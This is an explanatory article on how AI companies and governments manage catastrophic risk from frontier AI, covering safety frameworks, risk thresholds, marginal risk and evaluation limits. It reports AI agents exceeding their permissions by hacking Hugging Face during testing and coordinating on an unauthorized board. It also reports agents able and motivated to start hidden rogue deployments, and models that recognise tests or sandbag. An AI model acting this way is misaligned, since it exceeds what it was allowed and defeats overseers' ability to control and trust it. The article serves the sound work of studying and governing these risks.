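# Managing Catastrophic Risk from Advanced AI in Companies and Governments, and Whether It Gets Too Little Priority

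## Catastrophic risk from advanced AI and who manages it

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out long computer tasks by themselves. The companies that build them say these abilities could also contribute to a catastrophe. In this field, catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, vast economic damage or lasting loss of human control over AI.

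There is no agreed threshold for how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, cites the British government's National Risk Register, which sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the term for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population, and calls a risk existential if humanity could never recover from it. Counted in people, the second threshold for catastrophe is several hundred thousand times the first. Company policies use thresholds near the lower one.

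AI companies do most of the work of preventing such harm. They follow safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company finds, assesses and reduces catastrophic risk from its models. Governments have begun to require these policies and, in some places, to inspect them. People disagree about whether companies and governments give this work enough priority.

### From training to release

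*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides AI model development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network and adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts this base model to its uses. Engineers give it worked examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning), and test it between rounds of training until it meets their specification.

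Next they build a system around the model, which may include filters that block dangerous requests and software that lets the model use a browser or run code. A model that pursues goals through such tools with little supervision is called an agent. The company can deploy the system internally, for its own programming and research, or release it to outside users. Outside users mostly reach a model through the company's servers, though some companies publish the weights for anyone to download. Finally, the developers monitor and update the system while it is in use.

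Releasing a model gives access to people who want to do harm with it. Publishing the weights makes that access permanent, since no one can recall them and users can strip out the safeguards. But several kinds of harm can happen without a release. For example, a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the company's filters. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve policies, eleven of which contain security rules against such theft.

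Testing can go wrong too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board.

Internal use carries a related danger. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), evaluators studied the agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without any human knowing, and that they plausibly had a motive to do so. The finding applies to models that no customer had used, though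 keeping such a deployment running against people trying to shut it down would be much harder than starting one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for a checkpoint even before internal use, with structured safety documentation required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### The three dangers that frameworks track

Company frameworks address only some of the harms AI might cause. The Frontier Model Forum finds its members converging on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (in practice mostly biological and chemical ones), advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour that escapes human control. In Grey and Segerie's terms, weapons and cyberattacks are mainly problems of misuse, where a person uses AI to cause harm intentionally. Loss of control is mainly a problem of misalignment,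 where the system pursues outcomes its developers did not want. The Hugging Face break-in shows that these categories overlap, since it was a cyberattack without a human attacker. Company frameworks mostly leave out the systemic risks that Grey and Segerie also describe, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power, which no single actor intends.

The fear about biological and chemical weapons is that AI will give attackers expertise they now lack. Diagnosing failed laboratory work usually takes experience, but a model can coach a beginner through it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a recent model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This evidence concerns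 access to knowledge more than the ability to produce a weapon. An attacker must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out the procedure, which some experts think remains very difficult. The risk is hard to measure directly because researchers who tested the whole process could break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons.

The evidence on AI-enabled cyberattacks comes from real software and real intrusions. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system by itself found 77% of the vulnerabilities planted by the organisers. In November 2025 a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, knew of no real-world attack that a general-purpose AI had carried out from end to end. The Hugging Face incident came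 about seven months later. Defenders can use the same skills to find and patch flaws first, so it is unclear which side gains more.

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require three things together: abilities good enough to defeat oversight, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives the system the necessary access and permissions. The tendency could arise by accident, because developers train models on measurable stand-ins for what they want, and models can learn the wrong lesson. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

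Experts disagree widely about where this leads. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged at the end of 2025 that existing systems could not yet pose the risk. METR's finding a few months later makes systems look closer to posing it, but does not refute that judgment, since people could presumably still shut down a minimal rogue deployment.

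Many developers track automated AI research alongside loss of control. A system that did the work of AI researchers would leave less time to deal with every other danger, and AI development might outpace the institutions meant to govern it. Of the twelve policies METR compared, eleven named biological or chemical weapons, but only six named automated AI research. Meta's policy named neither automated AI research nor loss of control.

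### The risk-management cycle

Hazardous industries share a routine for dealing with dangers of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its version from ISO 31000, an international standard. An organisation identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe it would be, and evaluates the result against its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. It then treats the risk until it falls within that limit. Throughout, it monitors whether its assumptions still hold, and it governs the process by deciding who is responsible for what.

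Suppose a water company keeps a tank of chlorine near a town (the figures are invented). The company identifies the danger that a valve fails and gas drifts over the houses. Its analysis uses the record of similar tanks, which have had one serious leak per thousand years of operation, and wind data, which suggest that one leak in ten would reach the town, so the risk is one in 10,000 per year. The tank fails the evaluation because the company's tolerance is one in 100,000 per year. As treatment, engineers add an automatic shut-off that works in nineteen leaks out of twenty. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, is one in 200,000 per year and within the limit. Inspectors then check the shut-off every month, and a named manager has the authority to empty the tank.

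Frontier developers follow the same outline with other tools. They identify dangers through threat modelling, which means working out step by step how someone could use a model to cause a disaster. They analyse these dangers with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable catastrophic harm, and with red teams, who attack the system to find its weaknesses. Instead of a numerical tolerance, most use capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards. They monitor how people use the model after release, and their governance includes the internal review that decides whether to release it.

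### What is unusual about frontier AI

The water company's calculation began with a leak rate, but frontier AI has no comparable figure. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from the past failure rates of components. AI developers mostly describe risk in words, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and the numbers they do give often come from asking experts. There is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and developers have not yet built the models that matter most.

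A chlorine tank also has a single purpose, while a general-purpose model has countless uses, including many its makers never considered. Knowledge that helps a drug researcher may also help a poisoner. And unlike with the tank, people search for ways around the model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues mention that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get past some models' safety training. For a model, a failure rate like the shut-off's one in twenty may mean little once someone finds a new trick, even if it was measured last month.

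A reassuring test result is weaker evidence for an AI model than for a machine part such as a valve, whose function engineers know before they install it. AI developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, so they have to test it after training, and those tests can miss some abilities. Outside researchers gave certain models better supporting software and found stronger hacking skills than the tests before release had measured. Models can also sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use, and some scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment.

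The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Other industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, to show that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI concedes that safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Some researchers have begun adapting methods from those two industries, but Ziosi and colleagues find that this work is still limited.

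### From voluntary frameworks to law

METR introduced the idea for these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Governments then met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Seventeen Chinese companies made a separate set of safety pledges in December 2024.

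In 2025, the European Union issued a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with its AI Act, and California passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the way California applies the law to matter well beyond the state.

The US federal government still relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It centres on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees it as a sign that the country will continue with self-regulation.

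### Companies and public bodies

| Who | Role |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Builds the GPT models and ChatGPT; works under its Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic | Builds Claude; published the first framework |
| Google DeepMind | Builds Gemini; works under its Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta and xAI | Build frontier models, each under a framework of its own |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Build models and rent out the computing power on which others run theirs |
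| Nvidia | Designs the chips that most developers use; also builds models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry body through which member companies share safety practices |
| METR | Nonprofit that tests models and assesses companies' risks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body that tests frontier models and studies safeguards |
| European AI Office | Oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models |
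| State of California | Enforces Senate Bill 53 |

The outside bodies depend heavily on the companies they examine. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and let it use them for free. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that those three developers plan to open their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

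Public bodies can have the opposite problem of being independent but lacking power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, finds that the most capable models are advancing faster than the ability to manage their risks. It lists several gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, and a power to call a halt.

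## How much risk is acceptable

The water company could judge its chlorine tank by comparing the estimated risk with the limit. Frontier AI companies rarely have a reliable estimate, and most have never stated a limit.

### A limit on harm and a description of ability

A risk tolerance, which many authors call a risk threshold, limits the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. A complete one specifies the harm, the maximum probability and the period, for example at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template for AI in which the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.

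A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a known pathogen. Companies use capability as a stand-in for risk because capability is easier to test. But risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can get access and how well society has prepared.

Suppose two companies adopt the same capability threshold and both their models cross it. In this invented example, one in a hundred attackers who get useful help from either model would succeed. The first company screens its users and blocks most dangerous requests, so an attacker gets useful help about once in ten years. The second publishes its model's weights, and ten attackers a year get useful help. The yearly chance of a successful attack is about one in 1,000 for the first company and one in ten for the second.

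Neither company has to say which of these figures would be too high. It can promise certain safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability without saying how high a chance of disaster it would accept with those safeguards in place. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies were doing roughly this. The companies asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, but mostly did not ask how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can also make a threshold too strict, if other obstacles would have stopped the harm anyway.

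### Numbers in other industries

Regulators elsewhere do set numerical limits. Koessler and colleagues collected these:

| Field | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |
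| Public safety (many regulators) | Death of an individual | 1 in 1 million per year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in 1 million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The units make these limits hard to compare at a glance. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) converts the aviation limit into one catastrophic failure in about 114,155 years of aircraft operation.

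Where regulators set two limits, an operator whose risk falls between them must usually make it "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics find this rule vague.

Regulators agree fairly well on how much risk to one individual is acceptable, but not on the acceptable risk of accidents that kill many people at once. The acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths is 100,000 times higher in the British example than in the Swiss one. Most regulators seem to have copied their numbers from other industries, and few worked them out from costs and benefits. Maritime regulators tried to, by borrowing aviation's ratio of social benefit to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the benefit, such as scientific discoveries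 that earn the developer little.

How strict a limit is also depends on how many dangers it covers. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the old total of 90. This gives launch companies more freedom, because a rocket with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and almost none from the other two would fail the old rule but pass the new one.

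If a society set one limit on the total risk of AI catastrophe, it would have to divide that limit among weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and then among the companies whose models create those risks. Each company's share would be smaller than the total.

### What AI companies state instead

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, counts incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe harm, but sets no maximum acceptable probability of harm. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", the company will not deploy the model without further safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has nearly the same wording.

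Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons offer "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it. It also publishes risk reports, in which it explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. An earlier version of the policy went further and committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did.

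Microsoft promises to reduce risk to "an acceptable level", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds no risk modelling showing that the company's safeguards would achieve this.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes wording risk thresholds so that evaluators with the same resources reach the same verdict on a model. Words like "acceptable" and "sufficiently" don't meet this standard, because two evaluators could agree that a model has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether the company should release it.

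The EU's code of practice requires more structure. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must specify criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go on developing, selling or using a model. Their frameworks must justify these criteria and describe the risk tiers they use. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that the tiers must be measurable, refer to model capabilities and be set in advance, so that a company cannot relax them just before a release. But each company still chooses how much risk it finds acceptable, so the code does not ensure that the limits are strict.

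### The dispute over numbers

Companies accept some risk whenever they release a powerful model, whether or not they put a figure on it. Koessler and colleagues argue that choosing a figure before testing makes it harder to call whatever risk the tests reveal tolerable. It would also put different dangers on one scale. Nobody can tell whether a company's top tier for cyberattacks represents the same risk as its top tier for biological weapons, so safety money may go to the wrong place. A limit on harm also leaves companies free to find the cheapest safeguards that meet it. Since the harm would fall on the public, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limit.

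The main objection is that, without an accident record, estimates of such probabilities are too unreliable to compare with a limit. They also require knowledge that is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* points out that a developer may underestimate the risk by ignoring attackers' motives, or overestimate it by ignoring the practical obstacles in society.

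Estimating the risk of a biological attack shows how quickly such errors grow. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and giving each to a different assessor, so that no one can easily steer the result. If each assessor is wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the final figure is wrong by a factor of 243. The true risk behind an estimate of one in 100,000 could then be anywhere from about one in 400 to one in 24 million. That range is far wider than the gap between Britain's two nuclear limits, so the estimate could not show whether the risk is above or below either limit. A company under pressure to release a model could also choose assumptions that give a low answer, which would look scientific because it is a number.

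The imprecision of risk estimates is a good reason not to let a number decide close cases by itself, but a weaker reason to have no limit at all. If an estimate of one in 100 per year were 243 times too high, the risk would still be about one in 24,000 per year, far above a limit of one in a million. The complaint about false precision also applies only to the estimate, not to the limit. How much risk people should have to bear is a question of values, and a society can answer it before anyone knows how large the risk is.

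Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company or regulator would first set a limit on the risk it will tolerate, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level would become the capability threshold, which companies would mostly rely on for daily decisions. A risk estimate above the limit would not automatically block a release, but it could require the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

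### Marginal risk and total risk

Even after setting a precise limit, companies and governments must decide which risk it applies to. Many companies look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what rival models and other tools already create. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because no developer is responsible for all the world's hacking. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar rule in European transport regulation, which requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

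Whether a model's risk seems acceptable depends on the baseline. A company can compare its model with human experts, the technology of some past year, its own previous model or a competitor's model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider the comparison with a competitor unusual. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

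Companies can each stay within a limit on the risk their own model adds and still together exceed the total risk society accepts. Suppose, using invented figures, that society tolerates a yearly chance of AI catastrophe of 10 in 10,000, and five companies each release a model if it adds no more than 3 in 10,000 to the existing risk. If each model adds exactly 3, every company passes, but the fourth release brings the total to 12 in 10,000 and the fifth brings it to 15. If the companies then bring out better models and measure each one against the new, riskier market, all of them can pass again while the total keeps rising. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparison with earlier AI models can gradually normalise intolerable risk.

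The gap can be much larger when the models are interchangeable. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a group attempts an attack for which it needs AI help. The group tries all five models, and each model's safeguards have an independent 50% chance of failing. At least one model will almost certainly help, so the total risk is about 97 in 10,000 a year. With only four models, it would be about 94 in 10,000. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds only about 3 in 10,000 to the risk from the other four, the same figure as before, though the total is more than six times as high.

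In the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggests that with three to ten frontier developers, the total risk should be only three to ten times one developer's marginal risk. Another disputes this, and the example supports the objection, since the total there is about 31 times the marginal risk. Williams and colleagues offer a legal parallel in which a worker was exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

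The two examples call for different remedies. When models are interchangeable, it helps to use a fixed baseline from before any of them existed. Each model then adds 50 in 10,000 and clearly fails. Some current thresholds have such a baseline. OpenAI compares biological assistance to novices with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023. But *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. When the risks add up, a fixed baseline changes nothing, and someone has to divide society's tolerance among the companies. If each of the five gets an equal share of 10 in 10,000, its limit is 2 in 10,000, and none of the models would pass.

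The best defence of marginal reasoning is that a company controls only its own decisions. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one deprives honest users of its benefits and protects almost nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to published weights, and would reserve the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. A company that reasons this way may believe its presence lowers the total risk.

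Williams and colleagues point out that, for misuse, the defence works only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from combining the two. It is weaker still for loss of control. If one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model roughly doubles the danger, whatever the first company does.

Which risks to count also depends on who is deciding. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A single company may be right to treat its rivals' models as unavoidable. A government with power over all five companies can prevent those releases or require better safeguards for every model. In the example with interchangeable models, it should therefore base its decision on the full risk of 97 in 10,000.

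## Capability thresholds and the safeguards they require

A capability threshold works as a conditional promise to add safeguards. Keeping that promise takes five steps, and an error in any of them can make a dangerous model look safe.

### From a threat scenario to a decision

Almost every framework covers biological attacks by people without specialist training. Analysts start with a threat scenario, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a known pathogen but can't do it alone. They ask which of this person's obstacles a model could remove, and the answer becomes the capability threshold. Anthropic sets its threshold at AI that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

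Evaluators can't stage the whole scenario, so they test parts of it. They might ask the model to explain failed virology experiments, or compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. A good test also gives warning before a model reaches the threshold, because the model may improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic's policy once included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support predictions that precise.

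In its 2024 plans, Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of protection against misuse. Access controls limit who gets a less restricted model. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, score each request and then the answer as the main model writes it, so they can stop an answer partway through. Slower monitors reread conversations afterwards, with a model that is cheap to run scanning everything and a stronger one examining whatever looks suspicious. Finally, a response team patches new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Separate security measures protect the model's weights from theft.

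The last step is to judge whether the residual risk is low enough, and multiplying the safeguards' failure rates together can understate it. If three filters each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one request in 1,000 gets through. But a jailbreak that fools one filter may fool the others too, which could bring the rate close to one in ten. Filters can also have unknown gaps. According to the personal blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons in August 2026 after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, though the new rating was still no higher than "low".

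### The three main frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy has four capability thresholds. One covers known weapons, and another covers novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses the novel-weapons threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise design such a weapon. The third threshold covers AI systems with so much access inside an important organisation that they could sabotage it and make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

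For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. For novel weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to share policy recommendations with governments. Meeting its recommendation for the industry would probably require security at about level SL4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, enough to stop most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

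The first versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. The current version promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic does not yet match them. If Anthropic has close competitors and one of them has weak safeguards, neither promise applies.

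OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability levels for each. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development. The framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has worked out what the safeguards for the Critical level should be. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the Critical level for cyberattacks as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

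In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Two weeks later, the company still used the April 2025 framework to classify its Astra model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes this version's attention to misaligned models inside the company but criticizes the sections on safeguards for mostly leaving out how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

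OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides safeguards among research, internal use and release. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also stop a model's output in research within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

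Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) set them for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means using a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold for manipulation. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, added another kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas.

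| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research |
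| Before release | Misuse filters, access controls and security; published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk, from the High level | Review of a safety case once a model reaches a critical level |
| During development | Analysis of internal models that pose significantly greater risks; delay promised in two situations | Safeguards required at the Critical level | Some safeguards before a critical level; safety case for large internal deployments at advanced AI-research levels |
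| Published | Risk reports every three to six months; system cards | Findings with each frontier release | Reports with major models |

Other developers set their thresholds differently. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so an ability that attackers can get elsewhere may not count. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI tests a model with its safeguards on and accepts it if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. This rule is easy to check, but someone who tried 20 times would succeed about 64% of the time if each attempt had an independent one-in-20 chance of success. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's July 2025 framework, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, has "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that a model must not cross.

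### System cards and risk reports

A system card accompanies a new model and describes how the model was tested, the results, and its safeguards. System cards are useful for release decisions, but they contain little information about models that a company uses only internally, or about how several models and safeguards work together. Anthropic therefore also publishes risk reports, which cover all its released models on a given date, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, these include any internal model that does large-scale research on its own.

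If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The model can be in use throughout that time. Anthropic must also acknowledge in its reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

In its case on misalignment, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misbehaviour would do little harm, and that severe misbehaviour across many settings is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It then argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. These claims depend on one another, since a model with strong hidden abilities could also hide its misbehaviour and evade monitoring. But because the report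 states them separately, critics can at least challenge aSpecific claim.

Anthropic gives the full text of its risk reports to at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted version. METR staff wrote Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from the internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. The evaluators had far more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Readers can therefore learn METR's conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning behind it.

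### How evaluations mislead

A capability threshold concerns what a model could do with a determined user, but a test only measures what it did under certain conditions. Evaluators therefore try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or keeping the best of several attempts, though it thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. Repeated attempts can make a large difference. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts will solve it at least once in 20 independent attempts about 88% of the time. This matters most when an attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, as with code meant to break into a system.

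Tests can also become saturated, which means that models score so close to the maximum that the test can't show how much further their abilities extend. For example, two models might both complete nearly every task that takes an expert a few hours, although only one of them could run a month-long project. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed some lower level, but it can't show that the model is far from the threshold. A company needs to show this if it wants to release the model without stronger safeguards. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research were saturated.

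A model that recognises a test creates a different problem, which more trials and harder questions may not fix. It might behave better than it would in ordinary use, which distorts tests of its inclinations. It might also do badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, which distorts tests of its abilities. Anthropic's August report lists two limitations: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and they may have stronger hidden abilities. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, analysts should consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

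These errors mostly make models look safer than they are. The opposite error is to treat success on an isolated task as success in the whole scenario. A model that answers every laboratory question correctly may still be of little use to someone who can't get the materials. Companies can reduce this error with longer, more realistic trials, but a newer model may be ready before the trials finish.

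### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Because of these limits, a company can often show that a model has a dangerous ability but can rarely show that it lacks one. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 without waiting for proof of a dangerous ability. Anthropic had already begun in 2024 to require a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, rather than just a failure to find the ability.

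How sure a company should be that a model has crossed a threshold before adding safeguards depends on the cost of adding them needlessly and the cost of omitting them when they are needed. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost $20 million a year, and that releasing a model past the threshold without them adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the safeguards would prevent all of that loss, they are worth their cost whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 2%. In this example, a company that waited until a crossing seemed more likely than not would add safeguards far too late.

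Anthropic applied a version of this rule to automated research. In February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, which was close to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

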